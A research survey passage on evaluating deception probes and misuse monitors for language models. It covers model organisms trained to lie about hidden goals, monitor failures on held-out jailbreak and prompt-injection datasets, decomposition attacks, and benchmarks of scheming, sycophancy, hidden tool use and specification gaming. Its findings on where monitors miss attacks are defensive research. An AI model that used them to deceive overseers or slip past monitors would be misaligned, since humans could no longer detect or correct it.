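The prompted model and the trained organism also differ in their context, not only in their weights. The system prompt states the user's gender, so a later denial contradicts something the prompted model has just read. The trained organism's context contains no such statement. This kind of evidence can greatly affect a probe's performance. When Hollinsworth and colleagues added an earlier turn in which the organism displayed its hidden behavior, their probe's AUROC rose on all eight organisms tested. On the mathematics organism, it rose from 0.63 to 0.93 with no change to the weights.

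A fuller design would cross the weights with the system prompt.

| | With the system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Tested | No secret, so no lies |
| Fine-tuned model | Missing | Tested |

The missing condition is easy to test by giving the fine-tuned models the prompt again. If the did-you-lie probe's performance recovers, much of the drop came from the secret being absent from the text. If it doesn't, fine-tuning is the more likely cause. Having the fine-tuned models tell ordinary trivia lies would also help show whether fine-tuning harms the probe on lies unrelated to the secret.

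### One family, and beliefs verified in the chain of thought

All 13 organisms come from Qwen3.5 27B or Qwen3.6 27B, so we can't tell from these results whether trained lies are equally hard to detect in other families. Llama would be a poor choice for testing this because the original Llama 3.3 70B often confesses to hidden behaviors it doesn't have. On questions about four of the behaviors, it falsely confessed 31 times out of 160, compared with once for Qwen3.5 27B and four times for Qwen3.6 27B. A wrong answer from a Llama organism might therefore reflect poor self-knowledge rather than a lie.

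The judge also has an advantage because it reads the same chain of thought that Cooney and colleagues used to select responses. To make sure that an organism believed what it was hiding, they kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the belief. We can't infer from the judge's score of 0.82 how it would do on a model that hides a goal without writing about it.

Because the organisms were trained on written reasoning, they could have learned to write "I know the user is female" as automatically as the denial, without believing it. Cooney and colleagues checked for this with tasks that draw on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. This is fairly good evidence of a real belief, since many of these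 tasks can be answered acceptably without it.

The low scores are partly due to the detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the seven organisms built on Qwen3.6 with their own probe and got a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. Their probe combines several layers and many tokens, and they trained it on far more varied data. They also changed the questions and the point at which the probe reads the model. Their best single-layer linear probe reached 0.86, so the more complex design accounts for a little under half of the gap. They haven't separated the effects of the other differences.

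In that retest, the probe read each denial with the chain of thought still in place, which included the hidden goal. With the chain of thought removed and denials of other goals used as the honest examples, the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90. Probes can therefore detect some trained lies, although the mathematics organism was difficult in both tests.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

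Fine-tuning changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with lying. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models built on seven original models. For each one, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then converted the average into words. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". An AI agent with access to such clues identified the purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

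*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested whether the content of the training data matters. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, using the same settings. Probes separated the two copies almost perfectly on four of the five models. But in a control experiment, fine-tuning itself was detectable from the first layer with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, whatever the training data contained.

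A probe that distinguishes a model trained to lie from its original may have detected only the fine-tuning, much as the text detectors learned to identify the model. Comparing two fine-tuned copies rules out this explanation, but all the examples with a given label still come from one copy. Zolfaghari's probes fell to near chance when the questions were paraphrased, so they had probably learned something tied to the wording rather than a general sign of dishonesty.

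The best control is a model with benign fine-tuning that uses the same questions, amount of data and training settings as the lying model. Two such controls would be useful for the gender organisms.

| Fine-tuned model | Assumes the user's gender | Denies knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Yes |
| Open | Yes | No |
| Uninformed | No | Yes |

A lie detector should flag only the model that lies. If it also flags the uninformed model, it may be responding to the denial or to traces of the training topic. If it flags the open model, it may be detecting the assumption about gender.

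Cooney and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem because their lies and honest answers come from the same organism. A monitor can't distinguish them by a fingerprint that is equally strong in every response, but it could still use one that strengthens on the trained topic, because the questions that draw out lies concern that topic and the control questions don't.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide a stronger control, using a model organism whose hidden goal depends on the customer. When the system prompt describes an enterprise customer, the model steers its answers about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company and denies having this goal. When the prompt describes a free-tier customer, it behaves like the original model. The two system prompts differ only in their last line. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier denials, so a fingerprint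 that is always present can't explain the result.

Model organisms can also be built to leave weaker traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, although the model sometimes learned the intended behavior less well. Cooney and colleagues mixed in trivia to preserve the models' general abilities, which may also have weakened the traces.

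### Changing family and format together

*Rift* partly crosses model family with prompt source, using Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. It describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. These 48 numbers have the same meaning in every model, so a probe trained on one model can score another.

Each model answered questions about the same 24 facts honestly and falsely. The false answers came from either the fiction game or the bluffing game. The table gives average AUROCs.

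| | Same game | Different game |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Needed as a baseline | 0.873 |
| Different family | 0.933 | 0.821 |

Whether the two changes interact depends on the baseline. If it is 1.000, changing the family lowers performance by 0.067 and changing the game lowers it by 0.127. These losses add up to 0.194, close to the actual loss of 0.179 when both change. If the baseline is 0.95, the separate losses add up to only 0.094 and the actual loss is 0.129, which would suggest that each change increases the loss from the other.

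With at most 24 lies and 24 honest answers per test, a probe at chance has a standard error of about 0.08, so differences between individual pairs of models mean little. The averages are more reliable, but they reuse the same three models and 24 facts.

The average of 0.933 also comes from prompts without the length-matching filler that made transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fail. With the filler, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87–0.90.

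The design also has no large models, no spontaneous lies and no lies instilled by training. The largest of the three models has 3.8 billion parameters, and in both games the model is asked to say something false. The most useful addition would be honest answers within each game, which would separate the effect of lying from the effect of being asked to lie.

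## Misuse monitors: held-out datasets and single-generator benchmarks

Researchers usually assemble misuse data from existing collections. One contains harmful requests, another contains emails with hidden instructions, and the harmless examples often come from other sources. This encourages the shortcut described earlier, in which a monitor recognizes the collection instead of the misuse.

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much of its performance a monitor keeps on a dataset that was left out of its training entirely. It uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email) and ordinary requests. The monitor is a linear probe applied to the model's activations at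 the end of the user's message, before the model replies.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains as many monitors as there are datasets. Each monitor learns from every dataset except one, and the tester scores it on the one it missed:

LODO_*i* = Metric(*f*_−*i*, *D*_*i*),

where *D*_*i* is the held-out dataset and *f*_−*i* is the monitor trained on all the others. Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random instead, so the monitor trains and tests on the same datasets.

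The paper merges two datasets that share a system prompt, which leaves 17 datasets to hold out. The table gives AUROCs for probes on four models.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the two scores for the smallest model are 16.9 points apart.

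All four models processed the same prompts, so this part of the test changes the model and keeps the data fixed, although each model also has its own refitted probe and choice of layer. The effect of the model depends heavily on the dataset. On a dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks on the Llama model and none on the smallest Qwen model. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 28.7% of these attacks when it read a middle layer and 64.8% when it read the last layer.

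One likely reason for the near-perfect cross-validation scores is that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier can label every prompt in those 11 datasets correctly by recognizing the dataset. The published dataset sizes and label shares imply that a classifier given only each prompt's source dataset would be about 90% accurate and have an AUROC of 0.97, higher than any of the four probes scored on held-out datasets.

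Single-class datasets are probably not the only cause. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when the dataset was new, so single-class test sets alone can't explain the drop. Shortcuts learned from single-class training sets could still explain it, if those sets stayed in the training data.

The activations contain the information needed for the shortcut. A dataset-identity classifier, which predicts which dataset a prompt came from, was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the misuse probe. It reached the 96.6% mentioned earlier using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of rarely active features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right only 14% of the time.

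The paper tests whether the misuse probe relies on this information by removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets and retraining the probe. Its average accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, although it should have risen if these directions had only misled the probe. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on the tool-output attacks. These directions apparently also carry some of the information that identifies an attack. In a separate test, removing 14 suspected shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and the paper doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

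The held-out AUROC may also exaggerate the loss. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so the paper pools the scores of all 17 monitors. Monitors can score on different scales, and their best thresholds varied widely. A monitor that ranked its own test prompts perfectly could still lower the pooled AUROC if all its scores were unusually high or low.

### What leaves with a dataset

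Holding out a dataset usually removes its source, subject matter, format, type of attack and labeling rules together, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to any one of them. For example, accuracy on one collection fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when it was held out, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Both collections mix attacks with benign prompts, and the reason for the larger drop on the first can't be determined from these figures.

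Holding out a dataset doesn't always remove all of its prompts from the training data, either. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, have exact duplicates in another dataset, so some supposedly new benign prompts had already appeared in training.

Leave-one-category-out testing removes every dataset assigned to one category. The paper compares the two methods on the Llama model.

| Test category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the category held out |
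|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The test prompts are the same in both columns, so only the training data can explain the differences. The large drop for harmful requests suggests that training on one of the two datasets in that category had improved the monitor's performance on the other. The two datasets' prompts also lie close together in activation space, so the monitor may have relied on their similar style as much as on the type of request.

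The small change for jailbreaks is weaker evidence that the monitor can handle an unfamiliar attack. The category contains only two datasets, and some of the mixed collections also contain jailbreaks, so the monitor had probably seen others in training. Accuracy on the email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also removed from the training data, so more examples of the same category can evidently make a monitor worse.

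A category's average can also hide large differences between its datasets. When each dataset was held out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in the public AdvBench dataset but 42.8% of those in the public HarmBench dataset. The low HarmBench figure was partly due to where the probe read the activations. Reading four tokens later raised it to 65.0% but cut detection of the email attacks from 71.4% to 29.1%. A tester who fixed the reading position in advance would have attributed both failures to the datasets.

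### Holding out a level or a combination

A crossed design like the one suggested earlier for deception probes can show which property of a new dataset makes a monitor perform worse. Suppose a tester builds prompt injections with three carriers (emails, web pages and code files) and three goals (leaking data, making a payment and changing a setting). Each of the nine combinations includes attacks and matching benign material. The tester varies the monitor's training data but always tests it on payment attacks in emails. The scores below are invented.

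| Left out of training | New at test time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the test examples | Nothing | 0.96 |
| Payment attacks in emails | The combination | 0.94 |
| All emails | The carrier | 0.90 |
| All payment attacks | The goal | 0.72 |
| All emails and all payment attacks | Both | 0.60 |

In the second row, the monitor was trained on emails and on payment attacks but never on the two together, and its score drops by 0.02. Compared with that row, the score drops by another 0.04 if emails are unseen (the third row) and by another 0.22 if the goal is unseen. If both are unseen, it drops by another 0.34, which is 0.08 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

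These are different kinds of generalization, and they call for different data. A monitor that generalizes to new combinations needs examples of every carrier and every goal, but not of every pairing. If a monitor fails on new goals, it needs examples of a wider range of goals, and collecting more emails will help little.

The test examples stay the same throughout, and the amount of training data should too. Leave-one-dataset-out testing usually keeps neither constant. It also leaves unclear which levels are new, since a training dataset may share the held-out dataset's format but not its subject, or its type of attack but not its format.

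### Unusual prompts and unusual responses

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), separates failures that involve unusual prompts from those that involve unusual responses. The researchers restricted the training data, as described earlier, because a commercial guard model's training data may already include every known kind of failure.

The labeled training conversations all start from prompts in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. A language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and a judge labeled them safe or unsafe. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows recall when the training data also included the other six kinds of failure.

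| Held-out failure | Group | Original training | Six other kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 30.7% |
| Hiding tool use | Prompt | 2.8% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | Response | 37.1% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | 49.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | Response | 82.7% | 88.5% |

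With the original training data, average recall is 12.4% for the prompt group, 56.6% for the response group, and 31.3% across all seven kinds. The paper's published average of 38.8%, cited earlier, is higher because it also includes unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.

Feng and colleagues trained guards on six Gemma and Qwen models of different sizes, and the difference between the groups appeared with all six. Average recall ranged from 3% to 13% in the prompt group and from 41% to 59% in the response group.

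Still, the difference can't all be attributed to unusual prompts. The three lowest scores all involve tools or code, while recall is higher for jailbreaks than for scheming. The prompt group also has unfamiliar responses, since lying about a tool is a new kind of misbehavior. The writers probably differ too, because some of the jailbreak conversations and all of the insecure code come from earlier collections, whereas a model wrote the training replies specifically for this benchmark.

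The response group is easier to interpret because its prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, so a new prompt source can't explain why the guard missed half of the sycophantic replies. The scheming replies, however, also include visible planning, so their format changes along with the behavior. The high recall for controlling replies may partly reflect similar examples in the guard's training data. A judge that checked this data for each held-out kind matched 7.8% of conversations to the description of controlling replies and less than 3% to each of the others, although Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to judge errors.

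To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the response, the benchmark would need examples of familiar misbehavior in reply to unfamiliar prompts. Jailbreaks come closest, because many draw out ordinary harmful content. The guard caught 46.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 90.8% of ordinary unsafe conversations, but the replies also came from a different source, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

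One test in MOOD does change only one property, the language. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, and the guard flagged none of them. A guard that labeled everything in Swahili safe would get the same result. Translating the unsafe conversations too would show whether the guard still detects them. When the researchers added a detector that flags activations far from the training data, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the safe Swahili conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data lowered this to 7.6%.

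The improvement in the last column of the table might come just from training on one test set that closely resembles another. For example, adding the data on hidden tool use alone raised recall for lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Feng and colleagues therefore trained six guards, each with one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. They compared this with one guard trained on all six kinds together.

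The six separate guards together caught 58.4% of scheming, and the single guard caught 81.6%. For sycophancy, they caught 58.8% and 58.2%, respectively. The separate guards had an advantage because each could flag a different 1% of safe conversations, for a combined false-positive rate of up to 6%. The single guard's lead on scheming is therefore good evidence that combining several kinds of data helped. But the single guard also had more unsafe examples than any of the separate guards, so the amount of data may have helped as well as the variety.

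### One model writes nearly everything

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) puts prompt injection and decomposition attacks on software agents into a common format. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into steps that look harmless individually. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Gemma 4 26B wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools' output. The users' requests and the openings of the injection transcripts came from earlier datasets. Those openings include turns by Claude, Gemini and other models.

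The researchers gave judges the same transcripts but asked one to rate the overall intent of the tasks and another to rate the assistant's current action. Both read the whole conversation up to that point. The table gives their AUROCs when Gemma was also the judge.

| What the judge rates | Decomposition, compared with harmless jobs | Decomposition, compared with refusals | Injection, compared with refusals |
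|---|---|---|---|
| Overall intent | 0.961 | 0.586 | 0.521 |
| Current action | 0.953 | 0.834 | 0.985 |

The first and last columns differ in their benign transcripts as well as in the attack. The benign decomposition transcripts contain different, harmless requests, while the benign injection transcripts contain the same kind of hidden instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow it. Spotting malicious text therefore helps a judge tell harmful from benign transcripts in the decomposition data, but is almost no help in the injection data. These two columns alone don't establish that judging overall intent works for decomposition but not for injection.

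The middle column helps separate these explanations. Its benign examples are copies of the harmful decomposition transcripts that end with the agent refusing to take the first harmful step. Changing only the benign examples lowers the intent judge's score by 0.375, which is most of the drop between the outer columns. The choice of benign examples can therefore matter more than the type of attack. The refusals also complicate the comparison, because this judge gave the refusal message an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently treating the agent's stated concern as confirmation of the user's bad intent.

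With a single generator, a change of writer can't explain most differences in the results, but the results may depend on how Gemma writes. This is a concern for the action judge because, in every harmful injection transcript, the agent's first response to the hidden instruction had to name its target or say that the agent was following it. The researchers regenerated 426 of the 1,881 harmful transcripts under an explicit rule to ensure this. Another agent might carry out the instruction without announcing it, so the judge's score of 0.985 may be optimistic.

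Pramod and colleagues try to answer the objection in three ways. They first repeated the main comparisons with other judge models. Rating the action worked better than rating intent for all nine models that rated both on injection, so the result doesn't depend on Gemma recognizing its own writing. But every judge read the same transcripts, and the researchers accept that changing the judge can't remove effects of the generator.

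They also checked whether the decomposition transcripts were easier to flag because Gemma had the attacker's overall goal when it wrote them. They had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without the goal. The intent judge's AUROC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. However, 34 of its 40 first flags on the rewritten transcripts came at user messages, which Gemma had not written. The test therefore provides little evidence about the action judge, which rates the messages that Gemma did write.

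The benchmark reproduces three effects that earlier work found with other generators and monitors. For example, judges do better on decomposition when they read the whole conversation instead of a single message. The advantage was between 0.033 and 0.089 on the nine models tested, but the requests were the same ones that first established the effect. Reproducing known effects suggests that the transcripts preserve some important features of the attacks, but it can't confirm a new result, such as the advantage of rating actions on injection.

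To answer this directly, a second model could complete the same requests, and several judges could each evaluate both models' completions. This should take little compute, because the researchers estimate that generating the whole benchmark took 8 to 11 hours on a single H200 chip.

Some of the benchmark's smaller tests already isolate a possible cause. Llama Guard 4's AUROC was 0.913 on decomposition and 0.803 on injection. The model accepts only alternating user and assistant turns, so the researchers had merged some messages, which might have hidden the injected instructions. Giving each message its own turn lowered the AUROC by 0.012 on a sample of injection transcripts, so the merging did not explain the weaker result on injection. In another test, the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests into the decomposition attacks. This changed the AUROC of the Gemma judges by at most 0.012,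 although recall fell by up to 5 points.

### Paired replies, production conditions and severity

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a misbehaving response with a benign response to the same task to control for the request. It has 1,505 pairs in three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored). A monitor that reacted only to the subject of the request would flag both responses in a pair or neither.

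The pairs don't remove every clue. In the sycophancy category, a hint in the prompt leads a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, so a monitor could do well by checking whether the answer is correct, as the judge tested by Lin and colleagues tended to do. The hint also has to appear in both halves of the pair or in neither. Otherwise the hint would reveal the label.

Comparisons between the three categories are harder to interpret because their tasks differ. The safety pairs combine general questions with programming tasks, the sycophancy pairs use tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and the gaming pairs come from areas such as software engineering and incident response. If a monitor misses more gaming than sycophancy, the difference in tasks could be the reason. Yang and colleagues' experiment, which fine-tuned a small Qwen model on up to 153,581 examples,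 has a similar problem. Training on familiar, easily produced misbehavior improved detection of similar cases but did not reliably improve detection of new ones. The new cases were more subtle, but they also involved different tasks and sources, and any of these differences could have affected the result.

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on longer inputs, more turns and different types of attack, all changes that a deployed monitor would meet. The monitored model and the subject, cyber misuse, stayed the same. This narrows down the cause of a failure much more than holding out an arbitrary dataset would. But naturally long conversations also tend to contain more turns and more unrelated material. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could place the same request in harmless documents of different lengths while keeping the number of turns fixed.

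BELLS, a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, crosses the severity of the harm with the sophistication of the attack, so a tester can check whether disguising a request makes a monitor miss more at one level of severity than at another. The effect of disguise within each level is more informative than the main effect of severity, because a good monitor should flag harmful requests more often than harmless ones anyway. If disguise lowers the flag rate for harmful requests, the monitor is missing attacks, and if it raises the rate for harmless ones, the monitor may be reacting to the disguise itself.

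### Which factors each design separates

All six projects compare several monitors on the same data, so their comparisons between monitors are better supported than their explanations of why a particular monitor fails. The table shows how each design treats the data. "Monitored model" includes the model that wrote the text, and a dash means the design doesn't set the factor. Persona has no column because none of the designs treats it as a separate factor, although some jailbreaks include role-play.

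| Study | Monitored model | Prompt source | Task domain | Attack or misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Varied alone, with refitted probes | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others |
| Feng and colleagues, unusual prompts | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others |
| Feng and colleagues, unusual responses | – | Fixed | Fixed | Varied alone, except for the format of scheming |
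| Pramod and colleagues | Fixed, except for injection openings | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others |
| Yang and colleagues | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others | Varied with others |
| Kramár and colleagues | Fixed | Varied with others | Fixed | Varied with others |
| BELLS | – | – | – | Varied alone, within each level of severity |

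## How far the results extend beyond the models and prompts tested

A crossed design explains the results in the cells that a tester ran. Developers usually also want to know how a monitor will perform on untested models and prompts, but results from three model families may be of little use for predicting results on a fourth.

When the dataset changed from Iris to Notus in the contest data, the mean probe's AUROC rose by 0.073 on Nemotron and fell by 0.333 on Qwen and 0.348 on Gemma, an average loss of 0.203. For a claim about only these three models, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of transcripts. Each change has a standard error of at most about 0.041, so the average has a standard error of about 0.024, and the 95% interval for the average loss is 0.16 to 0.25.

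If the claim is about model families in general, the sample size is three. The three families' changes have a standard deviation of 0.239, so their average has a standard error of 0.239/√3 = 0.138. A standard deviation estimated from three values is so uncertain that the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from a loss of 0.80 to a gain of 0.39.

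The same calculation gives a much narrower interval for the baseline judge, which lost similar amounts on all three families. Its average loss was 0.405, and the interval for new families runs from 0.30 to 0.51. The contest therefore gives fair evidence that the judge would also do worse on Notus with a fourth family, but almost no evidence about whether the mean probe would. Both results come from a single pair of datasets.

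### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the claim covers only the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger population. The data can be identical in both cases, but the choice changes how much of the variation between levels counts as uncertainty.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about language in 1973. Researchers would test many people on a short list of words, then draw conclusions about the whole language as if the list contained all of it, a mistake Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials are nearly always a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, could produce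 false positives at ten times the intended rate or more.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real effect. Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed in 2014 that when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, adding more people usually doesn't bring power close to 100%. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low. Adding transcripts from the same few model families raises power only up to a similar limit.

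Prompts are easy to think of as a sample from a larger population, but whether to treat models that way is more debatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompts as random and models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of them. This suits a company that monitors one known model, but not a claim that a type of probe works on language models in general, or a plan to use the same method on next year's release.

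Treating model families as a random effect also has a weakness, because testers don't choose them at random. They tend to choose open-weight models that fit on their hardware. The resulting interval applies to new families that resemble the tested ones, so it may be too narrow for a much larger model or one with a different kind of training.

### The variance of an average transfer gap

Suppose a tester measures a monitor's transfer gap for several model families (*f*) on several new prompt sources (*p*). Each gap can be written as

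*g*_fp = μ + *a*_f + *b*_p + *c*_fp + *e*_fp,

where μ is the average gap in the whole population, *a* is the departure due to the family, *b* the departure due to the prompt source, *c* their interaction and *e* the error from using a limited number of transcripts. The variances of these four departures are the variance components. With *F* families, *P* sources and *n* transcripts in each cell, the average gap has variance

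σ²_F/*F* + σ²_P/*P* + σ²_FP/(*FP*) + σ²_E/(*FPn*).

Only the last term contains *n*. If gaps vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is at least 0.10/√3 = 0.058 with three families and at least 0.032 with ten, however many transcripts the tester adds.

The other terms add to this. The table uses illustrative values, with standard deviations of 0.10 between model families, 0.08 between prompt sources and 0.06 for their interaction, and a sampling error of 0.04 in each cell's gap.

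| Design | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|
| 3 families, 4 sources | 0.073 |
| The same, with four times as many transcripts | 0.073 |
| 3 families, 8 sources | 0.066 |
| 6 families, 4 sources | 0.059 |
| 10 families, 10 sources | 0.041 |

Quadrupling the transcripts changes only the fourth decimal place. For a claim about the 12 cells in the top row alone, the standard error is 0.04/√12 = 0.012. Even if the true average gap were zero, a tester who used that figure for a claim about new families and sources would report a statistically significant gap about three times in four.

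A developer who will monitor only the three tested model families, but expects new prompts, can drop the family term and keep the others. The standard error is then 0.045.

### Estimating the components first

The components in the table are invented, and a real test has to estimate them. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed a method for this, generalizability theory, in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard account. The theory grew out of educational testing, where a student's mark depends partly on which examiner reads the essay and which question the student answers. A generalizability study first uses a crossed design to estimate the variance components. A decision study then puts those estimates into a formula like the one above to predict the precision of designs nobody has run.

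If the aim is to compare monitors, the usual summary is the generalizability coefficient,

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_δ),

where σ²_M is the variance of the monitors' true average scores and σ²_δ is the error variance in the comparison. The error includes only interactions that involve the monitor. A family that lowers every monitor's score by the same amount doesn't affect their ranking. By convention, 0.80 is good enough.

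In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) demonstrates the method on simulated data. Three language models score 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agree closely (median 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the coefficient for a single model, wording and run is only 0.74, because another model or wording would rank the texts differently.

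| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Treating the three models as fixed raises the coefficient in the last row to 0.98. Kishore accepts that figure only for the narrower claim about what these particular models judge.

The estimates can be very rough. In the simulation, the variance due to some models scoring more harshly than others is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136 because there are only three models. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, since they are easy to add, and suggests that researchers with few models treat them as fixed and limit their claims.

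Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to about 350,000 real judgments, in which language models scored other systems' answers from 0 to 5. The main panel had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) and nine judges. With one judge, the coefficient can never exceed

σ²_S / (σ²_S + σ²_SJ),

where σ²_S is the variance between systems and σ²_SJ measures how much the judges disagree about which systems are better. The number of questions doesn't appear in this limit. On MT-Bench, a public set of conversation questions, the limit was 0.600 for the full panel and 0.798 for the six current judges, so no number of questions could get a single judge to 0.80. For a target of 0.75 under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 questions did as well as one judge with 77.

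The limit depends on the judging method. It rose to 0.986 when the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The same algebra applies to monitors, with model families replacing judges. If a tester ranks several monitors on Llama alone, extra Llama transcripts can't make the ranking reliable for other families. How much this matters depends on how much the monitors' ranking varies between families.

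The closest example for probes is *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which shows that the prompts used to build an evaluation-awareness probe can change how its scores vary with model size. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that resemble ordinary use, then built a probe from each of the 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of this trend, and both of their results fall within that range.

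Model choice explained 0.8% of the variance in scores. The coefficient for one pair of prompts was 0.018, and Noël projects that unlimited test questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Four models are too few to estimate these numbers well, and the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across three model families. In all three, however, the interaction between model and prompt was larger than that between model and test question.

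A tester can't assume that the shares of variance measured on one task apply to another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on ten prompts, the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. In the multilingual tests in *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), the choice of model explained 67% of the variance on language understanding, but on reasoning the largest share (46%) came from the interaction between model and benchmark.

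### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction can appear or vanish when the tester changes the unit of measurement. One alternative to AUROC is its logit, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), the log odds that the monitor ranks a random pair correctly. The scores below are invented.

| Family | Familiar data | New data | Change in AUROC | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.950 | 0.850 | −0.100 | −1.21 |
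| Qwen | 0.800 | 0.700 | −0.100 | −0.54 |
| Gemma | 0.800 | 0.544 | −0.256 | −1.21 |

Llama and Qwen show no interaction in AUROC but a large one in logits, while Llama and Gemma show the reverse. Both scales are valid, but AUROC counts wrongly ranked pairs, whereas the logit gives more weight to changes near the top of the range, where few errors remain.

The contest judge's AUROC fell by less on Nemotron than on Gemma (0.359 against 0.419), but the logit of its AUROC fell by more (3.02 against 2.80). Both differences are small enough to be noise, so a tester shouldn't base an explanation on either.

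Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. When the dataset changed, for example, the contest probe labeled "dyl" got worse on Qwen and better on Gemma, and such a rescaling cannot turn a gain into a loss.

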